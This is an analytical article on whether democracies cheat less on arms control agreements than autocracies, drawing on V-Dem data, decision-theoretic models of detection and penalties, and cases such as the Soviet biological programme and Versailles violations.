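# Regime type, transparency and cheating on arms control agreements

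## What counts as cheating, and how regimes and transparency are measured

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to limit, reduce or give up certain weapons, or the activities that produce them. Governments have signed such agreements on battleships, nuclear weapons, missiles, biological weapons and poison gas, and some later broke them in secret. Scholars and officials have long disagreed about whether a state's regime type, meaning its form of government, helps predict whether it will cheat. Some argue that elections, a free press and an inquisitive legislature make democracies more likely to comply. Critics reply that democracies have also evaded limits, that many dictatorships have kept to theirs, and that the stakes and the chance of detection matter more than regime type. The dispute now matters for proposed agreements to limit artificial intelligence, because the two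 leading developers, the United States and China, have very different political systems.

Regime type is only one possible explanation for why states comply with agreements. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, sorted the literature on compliance into four groups. Realists emphasize power and interest and expect law to matter little when the stakes are high. Functionalists think that states keep agreements that solve a common problem, partly because a reputation for breaking agreements would hurt them later. Other scholars emphasize domestic institutions or shared norms. Simmons also thought that efforts to test these theories were still at an early stage, partly because researchers had difficulty defining compliance.

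### Violation, abstention and withdrawal

Simmons borrows the political scientist Oran Young's 1979 definition of a violation as conduct that "departs significantly from prescribed behavior". This covers honest failures as well as deceit. Cheating, or covert violation, is narrower and means that a government authorises and hides a breach of an agreement in force. The Soviet Union did this when it ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that bans such weapons.

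Abstention, open withdrawal and suspension can be mistaken for cheating. A state abstains when it refuses to join an agreement it does not intend to keep. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear tests did not violate it. A state withdraws openly when it announces that it is leaving, as the United States did when it gave notice in December 2001 and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty six months later. A state suspends an agreement when it says it will stop performing some or all of its duties, and does so, but does not leave. Russia did this in 2023 with New START, the treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear arms.

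Disputed interpretations are harder to classify. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed tests of space-based defences, and Moscow rejected it. The administration did not hide its reading, but a government can also use a strained one as cover for cheating. Late performance, meaning a missed deadline, may be entirely innocent. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

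The definition of cheating affects the results. An analyst who counts open withdrawal as cheating will find more democracies that cheat than one who counts only hidden breaches. Some cases are also hard to classify. Simmons observes that negotiators often write agreements that permit a range of readings, and that governments are often deliberately ambiguous or slow. She adds that a rate of compliance needs a denominator, and it is far from clear what that would be. It is hard to count, for example, the chances to cheat that a state passed up.

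### Three ways to classify a regime

Elections are the usual starting point. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, draws on the ratings of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use the project's data to sort states into four types:

- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive.
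- An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough freedom of expression and association, or enough fairness, for them to be a real contest.
- An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections and protects those freedoms to a satisfactory degree.
- A liberal democracy does all this and also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

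Another approach measures executive constraints instead of elections. These are the power of legislatures, courts, parties or other bodies to block or punish what a leader does. Polity, an older dataset from the Center for Systemic Peace in the United States, rates them on a seven-point scale as part of its wider score of −10 to +10. A state gets 1 if nobody can block the ruler and 7 if a legislature or similar body has power equal to or greater than the executive's. V-Dem has separate indices for legislative and judicial constraints, so researchers can see when one weakens and the other does not.

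Both approaches put most dictatorships together at the bottom. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz separate them by who holds power. In a personalist dictatorship, one leader dominates the party, the army and the state, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq. In a party regime, the party controls careers and policy and can outlast any leader, as in the Soviet Union. In a military regime, a group of officers rules, as in Argentina from 1976 to 1983. Monarchies form a further group. The distinction has drawn most attention in work on nuclear proliferation, where personalist rulers differ noticeably from other dictators. Geddes and her colleagues coded China as a party regime, but their data end in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping took over the party. Many China specialists have since described a more personal form of rule.

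The table gives V-Dem's classifications and scores for the United States, China and five other states in 2025, the latest year available. All the indices run from 0 to 1. The electoral index covers the quality of elections and the freedoms around them. The liberal component covers checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties, and the Liberal Democracy Index combines the two.

| State | Regime type | Electoral index | Liberal component | Liberal Democracy Index |
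|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Jordan | Closed autocracy | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Iran | Electoral autocracy | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| North Korea | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

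In V-Dem's data, the United States lost its place among the liberal democracies for the first time in over fifty years, and its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Wike (2026), in *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, also found a decline across several evaluations. The decline is more certain than the change of category. Nord and colleagues mark the United States as a borderline case that measurement error could put back in the higher category. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between categories arbitrary and warn that states on either side of a line may be quite similar, but they describe the American fall as the largest in one year in the country's history. The underlying scores are therefore a better guide than the category names for comparing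 parties to a treaty.

A country's regime can also change while a treaty is in force. By V-Dem's measure, the United States was a liberal democracy when it ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, and it remains a party but is now an electoral democracy. Germany changed much more under the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed it after the First World War. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe 2018) traces German violations from 1919 to 1935, a period that begins under the democratic Weimar Republic and ends under Hitler. A dataset with one entry for "Germany and Versailles" could record only one of these regimes. It is sounder to record the regime in power when each breach began, and again if a new government continued it.

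### What transparency consists of

Transparency is how easily people outside the government can learn what it is doing. They can learn about a secret weapons programme through five main channels. Journalists can publish what they find, but on military matters they usually depend on someone inside. Legislators can ask where money went and summon officials, if they have the clearance and the will. Courts can order the release of documents, and they decide how severely the state may punish people who disclose them. Leaks come from insiders, and are more likely when more people know of the programme and the penalty for disclosure is lower. Foreign inspection, by visiting teams, sensors or satellites, depends on treaty rights and technology and does not require domestic freedom. The Soviet Union, for example, let American inspectors into its missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces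 Treaty of 1987, before it had held a competitive national election.

A country can therefore be fairly transparent without being a democracy. Singapore and Jordan score about the same as the United States on the liberal component (0.01 and 0.02 higher, well inside the margin of error), though V-Dem classes neither as a democracy. Even that component is only a rough measure of transparency, since Singapore does well on it although its newspapers need a government permit to publish. It also does not measure leaks or foreign inspectors' access, the two channels that matter most for exposing a hidden laboratory.

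The same separation appears over time in the United States. Its election scores did not change in 2025, but V-Dem re-rates elections only in election years, so the scores still describe the 2024 vote. Legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. An indicator of whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale of 0 to 4. Nord and colleagues conclude that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal activity by the executive, and a covert treaty violation would be one such activity.

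They also record steps affecting insiders and the press. President Trump dismissed inspectors general at no fewer than 17 agencies and the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal whistleblowers. The Defense Department told reporters to publish only "authorized" information. But the level matters as well as the trend, and the United States ranks far above most countries on freedom of expression (Stelter 2026, *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*).

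### A simple decision rule

A small piece of arithmetic shows where regime type could enter a decision to cheat. Let G be what a state gains from cheating that nobody detects, C what it loses if others catch it, and d the detection probability, the chance that other parties learn of the violation within a stated time. Set the value of compliance at zero. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − d)G − dC, and a state that follows the rule cheats when

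(1 − d)G > dC.

Rearranging shows that the risk of detection deters the state once d exceeds G/(G + C). If G = 10, this threshold is 20% when C = 40 and 50% when C = 10. An inspection system with a 30% chance of finding a violation would therefore deter a state that faces the heavier penalty but not one that faces the lighter penalty. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured G or C for a real government, and in practice the decision depends on the leader's own guesses at G, C and d.

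The five channels of transparency all contribute to d. Leaving out the courts for simplicity, suppose that over five years the press has a 10% chance of exposing a programme, a legislative inquiry 5%, a leak 15% and foreign inspectors 20%. If the channels were independent, the chance that all four miss would be 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 58%, so d would be about 42%. Without the three domestic channels, d would drop to 20%, and inspectors would have to be about twice as likely to expose the programme to make up the loss. Real channels are not independent, since a leak often starts the inquiry, but the calculation shows how better inspection can partly make up for a closed society's secrecy.

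"Democracies cheat less" can mean three things, because regime type could affect G, C or d. Under the rule, a state with G = 10, C = 40 and d = 30% complies, since d is above the threshold of 20%. A change of government could lead it to cheat in three ways, each of which changes only one of these values. If the new government wants the forbidden weapon far more, so that G rises to 40, the threshold rises to 50% and the state cheats. The threshold also rises to 50% if C falls to 10 because the new leader has less to fear from being found out, perhaps because he faces no audience costs, the punishment a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Finally, if the new government silences the press and frightens insiders, so that d falls to 10%, the state cheats because d is now below the original 20% threshold.

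An outside observer would see the same violation in each case, but the remedies differ. Better inspection directly addresses a low d but does much less about a low C, which calls for penalties the other parties are willing to impose. A high G may call for security guarantees or for no treaty at all.

C must also be net of whatever the violator keeps after detection. The Soviet Union, for example, built the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large early-warning station in Siberia, in breach of the ABM Treaty, although such a station is almost impossible to hide from satellites. Koch and colleagues found that likely detection did not deter Moscow because Soviet leaders assumed that the American response would be acceptable. If a state expects to keep the radar and face only complaints, C is zero or less, and the state will not be deterred whatever the value of d.

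The rule also treats the state as a single decision-maker, which governments seldom are. According to Koch and colleagues, the Weimar Republic's military was determined to evade the Versailles limits, while political leaders either sympathised or were too weak to resist. The army would have gained much of G, while the civilian government would have faced C from Britain and France.

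## The case that democracies are more reliable parties

Political scientists have offered several reasons why elections, legislatures and a free press should make democracies more likely than other states to keep their promises. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, set out to answer an older suspicion that democracies are unreliable because voters change their minds and governments then drop what their predecessors signed. Most of this work is about alliances, trade or crises. The arguments are harder to apply to a secret weapons programme because voters cannot see it, so each mechanism works only if the people who would punish the cheating find out about it.

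### Audience costs

The best-known mechanism comes from the study of crises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses, moment by moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down is punished politically at home, and the punishment grows as the public confrontation goes on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is therefore less likely to back down. Fearon expected democracies to have the stronger audiences and concluded that they could signal their intentions "more credibly and clearly" than authoritarian states.

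The reasoning applies to treaties if signing one counts as a public commitment. Audience costs add to C in the decision rule, so a smaller risk of detection is enough to deter the state from cheating.

But a leader faces audience costs only if the cheating is exposed. In Fearon's crises everyone can see a leader back down, whereas a covert violation may never come to light. Suppose that the gain from cheating (G) is 10, the chance of detection (d) is 5%, and exposure would bring the state a penalty of 10 abroad and 30 at home. The domestic penalty then lowers the expected gain from cheating only from 9.5 to 8, so the state still cheats. Audience costs also depend on voters objecting to the violation. Critics of the theory argue that people care more about whether a policy suits them than about whether it matches what the leader promised. A public that feels threatened, or that thinks the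 treaty is unjust, may even approve of the violation.

### Ratification and the control of money

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a government's promises become more credible when its legislature takes part in making them. Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that openness and constitutional limits help democracies make lasting bargains with one another.

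Ratification affects which democracies join a treaty. If a legislature wants the forbidden weapon, it will probably refuse consent and the state will stay out, so the democracies that do join will tend to be those with a low G. This improves democracies' record of compliance, but partly because some of them abstain. Once a state has joined, legislators who vote funds every year can ask what the money is for, which raises d. They can also refuse it, which lowers G because an unfunded programme produces nothing.

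Leaders can get round both. According to Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, the United States sets the highest bar to ratification of any democracy, a two-thirds vote in the Senate. They add that the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made it a political agreement to avoid that vote. President Trump later withdrew from it. They also used a database of 128 arms control agreements to test whether an agreement's design explains why some signatories never ratify. Neither the number of verification mechanisms, nor provisions for disputes, nor the choice between a bilateral and a multilateral treaty had a statistically significant effect. They attribute the failures to ratify to domestic politics instead, but they infer this from earlier literature and individual cases and did not test it.

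A legislature can fund a huge weapons programme without most of its members knowing that it exists. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, and only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for. That was in wartime, and no treaty forbade the project, but gaps in democratic oversight persisted after the war. Van Buuren (2025), in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, treats nuclear-armed democracies as "restricted" because part of what the state does is outside the reach of democratic processes.

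### Commitments that outlast a leader

Gaubatz accepted that democracies replace their leaders often, but argued that their values and institutions change much more slowly, so one government tends to keep its predecessor's promises. A state with a record of keeping promises has more to lose from being caught cheating, which raises C.

Turnover could also raise d, because each new government brings in ministers who did not start a secret programme and might gain from exposing the people who did. This requires officials to tell the new ministers about the programme, and the ministers to object to it. Harry Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president in April 1945, and he continued the project.

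Leadership turnover may weaken the commitment itself, however. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), the political scientists Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel examined whether states abandoned their military alliances after a change of leader brought different domestic interests to power. Such changes made non-democracies more likely to break an alliance but had little effect in democracies. This supports Gaubatz, but American arms control fits his argument less well. The United States left both the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal after a change of president, although it withdrew openly rather than violating them covertly.

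### Courts and domestic law

In many democracies, an official who breaks a treaty may also break domestic law. The American constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and in 1990 Congress made it a crime to develop biological weapons. Such laws raise C, though more for individuals than for the state. A laboratory director could go to prison over a programme for which the cabinet expects only a diplomatic protest. Officials who fear prosecution also tend to ask for written orders and legal opinions, which leave a trail and so raise d.

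Legal enforcement requires a prosecutor or plaintiff who knows of the programme and a judge who can see the evidence. Neither is likely while the programme stays secret. American prosecutors work for the executive, which would be running the programme. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret, a privilege the Supreme Court recognised in 1953. American courts are reluctant to intervene over treaties even when a president acts openly. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of a suit by members of Congress challenging President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan.

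### The press and leaks

A free press matters most when a programme is secret, because the other mechanisms depend on somebody finding out. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, since without one the public cannot reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. They add that a leader who controls the media gains flexibility at home but can no longer convince foreign governments that domestic politics constrains him.

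Slantchev (2004), in *The Watchful Eye*, is more guarded about what citizens can learn. In his model, they get information from the contest between the leader and the opposition, both of whom may distort the truth for political gain, and from the media, whose reports are noisy and may be biased. Both sources are worse than usual for a covert programme, because the opposition may lack security clearance and reporters may have no inside informants.

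The press can publish only what insiders disclose, and a leak becomes more likely as the number of insiders grows. Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one talks that year is then about 63% with 1,000 insiders and about 5% with 50. Press freedom makes each insider more likely to talk and to find a publisher, but a government can offset this by telling fewer people. Whether democracy raises d therefore depends on how small a programme can be and still produce a usable weapon.

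### Evidence from alliances

The main statistical evidence comes from military alliances, where researchers can compare what states promised with what they did. Gaubatz found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances, including those between a democracy and a non-democracy. This limits how far the finding applies to arms control, because the most important agreements there have usually been between rivals with different regimes.

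*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that states honoured their alliance commitments in wartime about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Non-democracies and major powers were more likely to default, and Leeds argued that both face milder consequences for breaking an agreement. States whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed were also more likely to default. Some later work on alliances suggests the opposite about democracies, but many scholars still believe that they honour alliances at higher rates, according to the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. The institute adds that the NATO members most exposed to Russia are also the most sceptical that their allies would defend them.

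These results support the arms control claim less than they appear to. A state cannot hide its failure to fight beside an ally, so the alliance record tests whether democracies face greater consequences for breaking a promise openly, but provides little evidence on whether they resist cheating in secret. Democracies also make more cautious promises, which are easier to keep. Between 1815 and 2003, alliances among democracies were more likely to require consultation than to commit their members to fight.

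### Why democracies might comply only with those who comply

In *Violating International Law Is Contagious*, Dothan (2022) makes a more conditional case. He starts from the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg's finding that democracies sign more treaties than autocracies and bring more cases to international courts. He thinks this is because democracies give the future more weight. An autocrat who loses power may lose his freedom or his life, so he will sacrifice his country's reputation to survive. Democratic leaders are freer to care about what happens after they leave office.

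Dothan describes compliance among democracies as a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. If half a stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, then hunting the stag is worth 4p on average, where p is the chance that the partner cooperates. This is better than taking the hare only if p is above 75%. A state that trusts its partner therefore prefers to comply even if nobody is watching, which means that its G in the decision rule is negative.

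Dothan argues that autocracies play a different game, a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gains by defecting whatever its partner does. When an autocracy breaks the law, the democracies that deal with it stop complying too, to avoid complying alone and gaining nothing. The democracies then come to distrust one another, and violations spread. Punishing violators or leaving a community that misbehaves could stop this, but Dothan thinks neither is realistic among sovereign states that share a planet.

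His argument is theoretical and concerns international law in general, and it is harder to apply to weapons for two reasons. First, it assumes that a democracy prefers mutual restraint to a secret advantage. If the weapon could decide a war, the hare may be worth more than half the stag, and the democracy faces the same temptation as the autocrat. Second, suspicion in the model is almost as damaging as proof. With the values above, a 30% chance that a rival is cheating reduces the value of cooperation to 2.8, less than the hare. A closed state that was keeping its word but could not show it could still lose a democratic partner.

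### The sceptics' harder version

American sceptics of arms control agree that democracies comply more, and see this as a reason to sign fewer treaties. Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states, because the hostility that creates the need for it also prevents it from working. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, builds on Gray and puts more weight on the difference between regimes. Authoritarian states, she writes, care less about compliance than democracies do, particularly when a treaty covers weapons that they need for their political aims. In the United States, by contrast, the separation of powers and relative transparency make deliberate subversion of a signed agreement "nearly impossible", so the United States ends up complying alone.

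Dodge argues that violators get away with cheating because of democratic politics. A government that has promoted a treaty does not want to tell voters that the treaty has failed, that they are less safe and that defence will cost more, so it is slow to accuse and slower to punish. She quotes Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, who wrote that "detecting violations is not enough" and that the consequences decide whether the violator gains. If she is right, democratic politics would raise C in the decision rule for a democracy and lower it for its rival.

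Some of her examples support this. Germany announced the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700, 19% more. The British Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence estimates, and one of its planners, who had helped negotiate the naval agreement with Germany, wrote that Britain's main safeguard was the signatories' "good faith". In 2014 the State Department found that Russia was violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the United States remained bound by it until 2019.

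The second case also fits Dothan's argument poorly. He would expect a democracy to answer a violation by quickly breaking the law itself. The United States took five years and then openly withdrew.

Sceptics often extend their complaint to intelligence, arguing that an open society lets its rivals verify its compliance without getting anything in return. A rival can learn a good deal about American forces from congressional hearings, published budgets and the trade press, while Washington needs satellites and spies to learn as much about a closed state. But this imbalance makes inspection more useful to the open state, which has more to learn from it. Hearings and budgets also do little to help a rival find a programme that the government has hidden from its own legislature.

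Dodge's evidence is not enough to support her general claim. She works mainly from violations and lacks the denominator Simmons asked for, so she cannot say how often autocracies cheat. She counts Russia's announced suspension of New START alongside hidden breaches. She also complains that Russia and China have not matched American restraint under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. By her own account, Germany was a democracy when it began violating the Versailles Treaty in 1919. Her point about enforcement is stronger and does not depend on who cheats more.

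### Support for arms control

Tobias Risse's 2025 study is the first global quantitative test of whether more democratic states support arms control more, according to the Peace Research Center Prague. Risse measured each state's preferences from its votes in the United Nations General Assembly between 1994 and 2016, coding 1,178 resolutions by hand and recording their co-sponsors. More democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons, whoever proposed them. He found no overall link for nuclear weapons, but democracies were more favourable to nuclear proposals sponsored by other democracies and less favourable to those from non-democracies.

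Risse argues that democratic institutions and norms encourage cooperation on conventional arms but only selective trust on nuclear arms. This resembles Dothan's account and Gaubatz's finding on alliances, because in all three the democratic advantage depends on who the other party is.

However, a state that supports arms control in the General Assembly will not necessarily comply with it. Resolutions on arms control do not bind the states that vote for them, and a state can easily favour limits on weapons it does not want. A vote is also public and demands little of a state, whereas a covert violation may gain it a great deal. Nor do states always behave as their formal positions suggest. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that took formal custody of the Biological Weapons Convention, was also its largest known violator. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, yet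 Washington has kept to its terms ever since, as Dodge herself complains.

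## The case that regime type is a poor guide

Critics of the democratic case disagree among themselves. Some think compliance depends on what is at stake and how well others can monitor it, so a state's form of government matters only indirectly. Others accept that leaders keep promises because someone at home can punish them, but argue that many autocrats can be punished too. Still others point to features of democracy that encourage governments to break their promises.

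### Stakes and monitoring

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why two rivals seldom avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing at the start to the outcome they expect it to produce. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can remove that fear by letting in inspectors. The difficulty, in their account, is that inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying.

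Their model has two states, A, which monitors, and B, which might arm. In each period they divide something worth 1, and each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. A either starts a costly conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers B a share. B can then spend k on arming, which works with probability λ. If it works, A learns of it at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors.

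Without a deal B arms, and A tolerates this, arms in reply or attacks. All of these waste resources, so a deal creates a surplus, S. A can offer B some of the surplus for not arming, and withdraw the offer on discovering a breach. If B admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here W is what B could expect from conflict once armed, and V is what B gets after A punishes it. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that A learns of the breach. The right side is B's expected gain from arming, minus the cost.

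The amount of monitoring a deal requires can grow quickly as attempts to arm become more likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, which makes all present and future shares together worth 10. Conflict would be worth 5 to A and 3 to B, so a deal leaves them 2 better off in total. B could get 9 from conflict once armed, and each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.3. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, A must detect at least about 29% of the failed ones for the deal to hold, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If the chance of success is 30%, the requirement rises to about 62%.

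Inspections can raise τ to the required level, but they may also expose B to attack, because a team that checks a base for banned missiles learns where the base is weak. If the team learns enough, A will do better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the deal, so B will refuse to let the team in. This upper limit on openness is the security requirement. In the example, inspections can improve what A expects from conflict by at most 23% if B's attempts have a 20% chance of success, and by at most 11% if they have a 30% chance. The limit tightens because a higher chance of success also improves B's alternative, which is to expel the inspectors and arm openly.

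An agreement needs a level of inspection that meets both requirements, and sometimes there is none. In this model, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, no matter how much B stood to gain from cheating, because they could make the monitoring as good as it needed to be.

How hard it is to meet both requirements depends on the weapon and the state. It is easier for warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian ships, than for cyber weapons, which are harder to spot and to tell from civilian software. Inspectors will learn few other secrets in a state where private firms run the relevant sites and the press already reports on the economy and the armed forces. They may learn many if the army runs the sites and the government hides corruption, shortages or dissent in the ranks. Closed states therefore face a harsher trade-off.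 Their rivals know less about them to begin with, so they need to accept more inspection to convince those rivals, but they can safely accept less.

Closed states should therefore find it harder to reach agreements. Coe and Vaynman expect pairs of open adversaries to agree more often than pairs of closed ones, a prediction they leave to future work. But their model does not imply that closed states will cheat more on the agreements they do make, because states in the model make a deal only when both would keep it.

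Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows how a closed state can resist inspectors without hiding a forbidden weapon. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had been in charge of concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was also helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

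Democracies have refused inspectors for similar reasons. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since governments could quickly call up conscripts and convert civilian factories to military use. Britain resisted inspection, fearing that it would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and make France doubt Britain's promise to protect it. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

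Better-designed inspections can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept this at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide incompetence. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

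These cases are better evidence about who signs than about who cheats. Coe and Vaynman also judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials wrote and said, already knowing how each negotiation ended. The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to fit into their account. It has no inspections and a biological programme is easy to hide, so their model suggests that any member that badly wanted the weapons would cheat. The Soviet Union did cheat, but more than 180 states have joined and most have apparently complied. The model can explain their compliance only if they had little to gain from such weapons.

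### Autocrats who answer to colleagues

In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), the political scientist Jessica Weeks extended the theory of audience costs to audiences other than voters. She argued that a leader can make credible threats without a free press or elections, as long as people at home are able and willing to act together to punish the leader, they disapprove of backing down, and foreign governments can see that the leader is vulnerable.

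Officials who want to remove a dictator are held back mainly by the fear of acting alone. They need to find out whether others agree, which is dangerous if the dictator controls the secret police. Those who owe their jobs to him may also lose them if he falls. Stalin and Saddam Hussein used their intelligence services to find dissenters, but Nikita Khrushchev had no police force of his own. In 1964 his opponents won the support of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and of majorities in the party's leading bodies before they acted. Nearly all senior officials kept their posts after his fall. Argentina's military junta likewise removed three leaders between 1976 and 1983.

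Weeks tested the argument on militarised disputes between states by measuring how often the target responded with military action. If democracies made more credible threats, their targets should have resisted less often. Earlier studies had found this pattern, but they treated autocracies as a single group. When Weeks separated them, democracies did no better than most types of autocracy. The exceptions were personalist dictatorships and some monarchies, along with new democracies and unstable autocracies, where outsiders could not easily tell whether anyone could remove the leader.

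One advantage of the argument is that senior officials may know of a secret weapons programme even when the press and voters do not. But the same officials may have approved the programme, and an elite that would remove a leader for a public humiliation may be content with successful cheating. The Soviet biological weapons effort grew in the 1970s under Leonid Brezhnev, who had to keep the support of his Politburo colleagues. They had no obvious reason to punish him for a breach that seemed to strengthen the country.

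Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, examined which regimes sign treaties and which comply with them. Only "bossism", a type of autocracy in which one ruler dominates a party-based regime, seemed to lack the constraints that make commitments credible. Bosses were more likely than democracies to enter agreements and less likely to comply with them, a result she calls "remarkably robust". Other autocracies differed from democracies only slightly or not at all. Chyzh concludes that earlier evidence for a democratic advantage may have come from classifying autocracies too crudely.

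Bosses may comply at a lower rate partly because they sign more treaties. Suppose a boss signs 80 of 100 treaties on offer and keeps 60, while a democracy signs 50 and keeps 45. The democracy has the higher compliance rate, 90% against 75%, but the boss keeps more treaties, which a ranking by compliance rate alone would miss.

The other party's regime type mattered too. Regimes of every type were more likely to sign an agreement, and less likely to comply with it, when the other party was a boss rather than a democracy. This is close to Dothan's idea that violations spread from autocracies to the democracies that deal with them. It also means that agreements with bosses have a poor record partly because the bosses' partners comply less.

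It is unclear why only party-based personal rulers should stand out. A personal ruler who relies on the army may face equally few checks, and Weeks's reasoning would apply to him too. Christopher Way and Weeks later found that personalist dictators in general were more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons. Chyzh also studied treaties in general, and a state can fail to comply with a treaty without deceiving anyone.

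Her result makes it very important to classify each country correctly. China belongs among the autocracies that comply about as well as democracies if it is still a party regime, but in the one group that does worse if Xi Jinping now dominates the party as a boss does. The classification depends on how far his colleagues can restrain him, which is hard for outsiders to know.

### Why democracies might defect

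Elections can weaken a state's commitments as well as strengthen them. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that democratic politics keeps changing whose interests the government represents, so the majority that supported an alliance at its signing may be gone by the time an ally needs help. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to aid their allies in a conflict.

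Leeds had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a broken promise, since Leeds counted a state as defaulting only if the specific terms of its treaty required it to act.

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser challenged the evidence from crises in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). They found that the datasets behind the earlier results contained few successful threats by democracies, and few explicit threats of any kind. The usual measure of success was also poor, because a target that did not respond with force may still have conceded nothing. Downes and Sechser instead used a dataset of 210 military threats, made between 1918 and 2001, that demanded some change from the target, and found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states.

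This weakens an important support for audience cost theory, but it does not show that democracies cheat. A threat can fail even if the target believes it, for example because the demand is too great. The criticism also affects Weeks's test, which used the targets' military response as its measure.

Writing about weapons in *Democracies Violating Commitments*, Khan (2008) argues that democracies behave responsibly on ordinary matters but act much like other states when they feel seriously threatened. Their leaders can manipulate or ignore public opinion, and constitutions often let the executive act without the legislature's approval. Frightened voters may also favour the most effective weapon available.

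Khan's example is the American policy of developing earth-penetrating nuclear weapons for possible use against non-nuclear states suspected of helping terrorists or secretly building weapons of mass destruction. It supports her argument only weakly, because the American pledge not to use nuclear weapons against such states was a political declaration connected with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not one of its articles. By her own account, the United States announced the policy, so it was not a covert violation. Congress also cut funding for the warhead, and the administration dropped the project in 2005.

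Nationalist voters could nonetheless make a government more willing to cheat. Under the decision rule, if G is 10 and C is 30, a detection probability above 25% deters the state. If the government expects to gain 15 at home when the public learns of the breach, perhaps because voters think the treaty was unfair, C falls to 15 and the threshold rises to 40%. Emergency powers and deference to official secrecy instead lower d by limiting what legislators and judges can find out.

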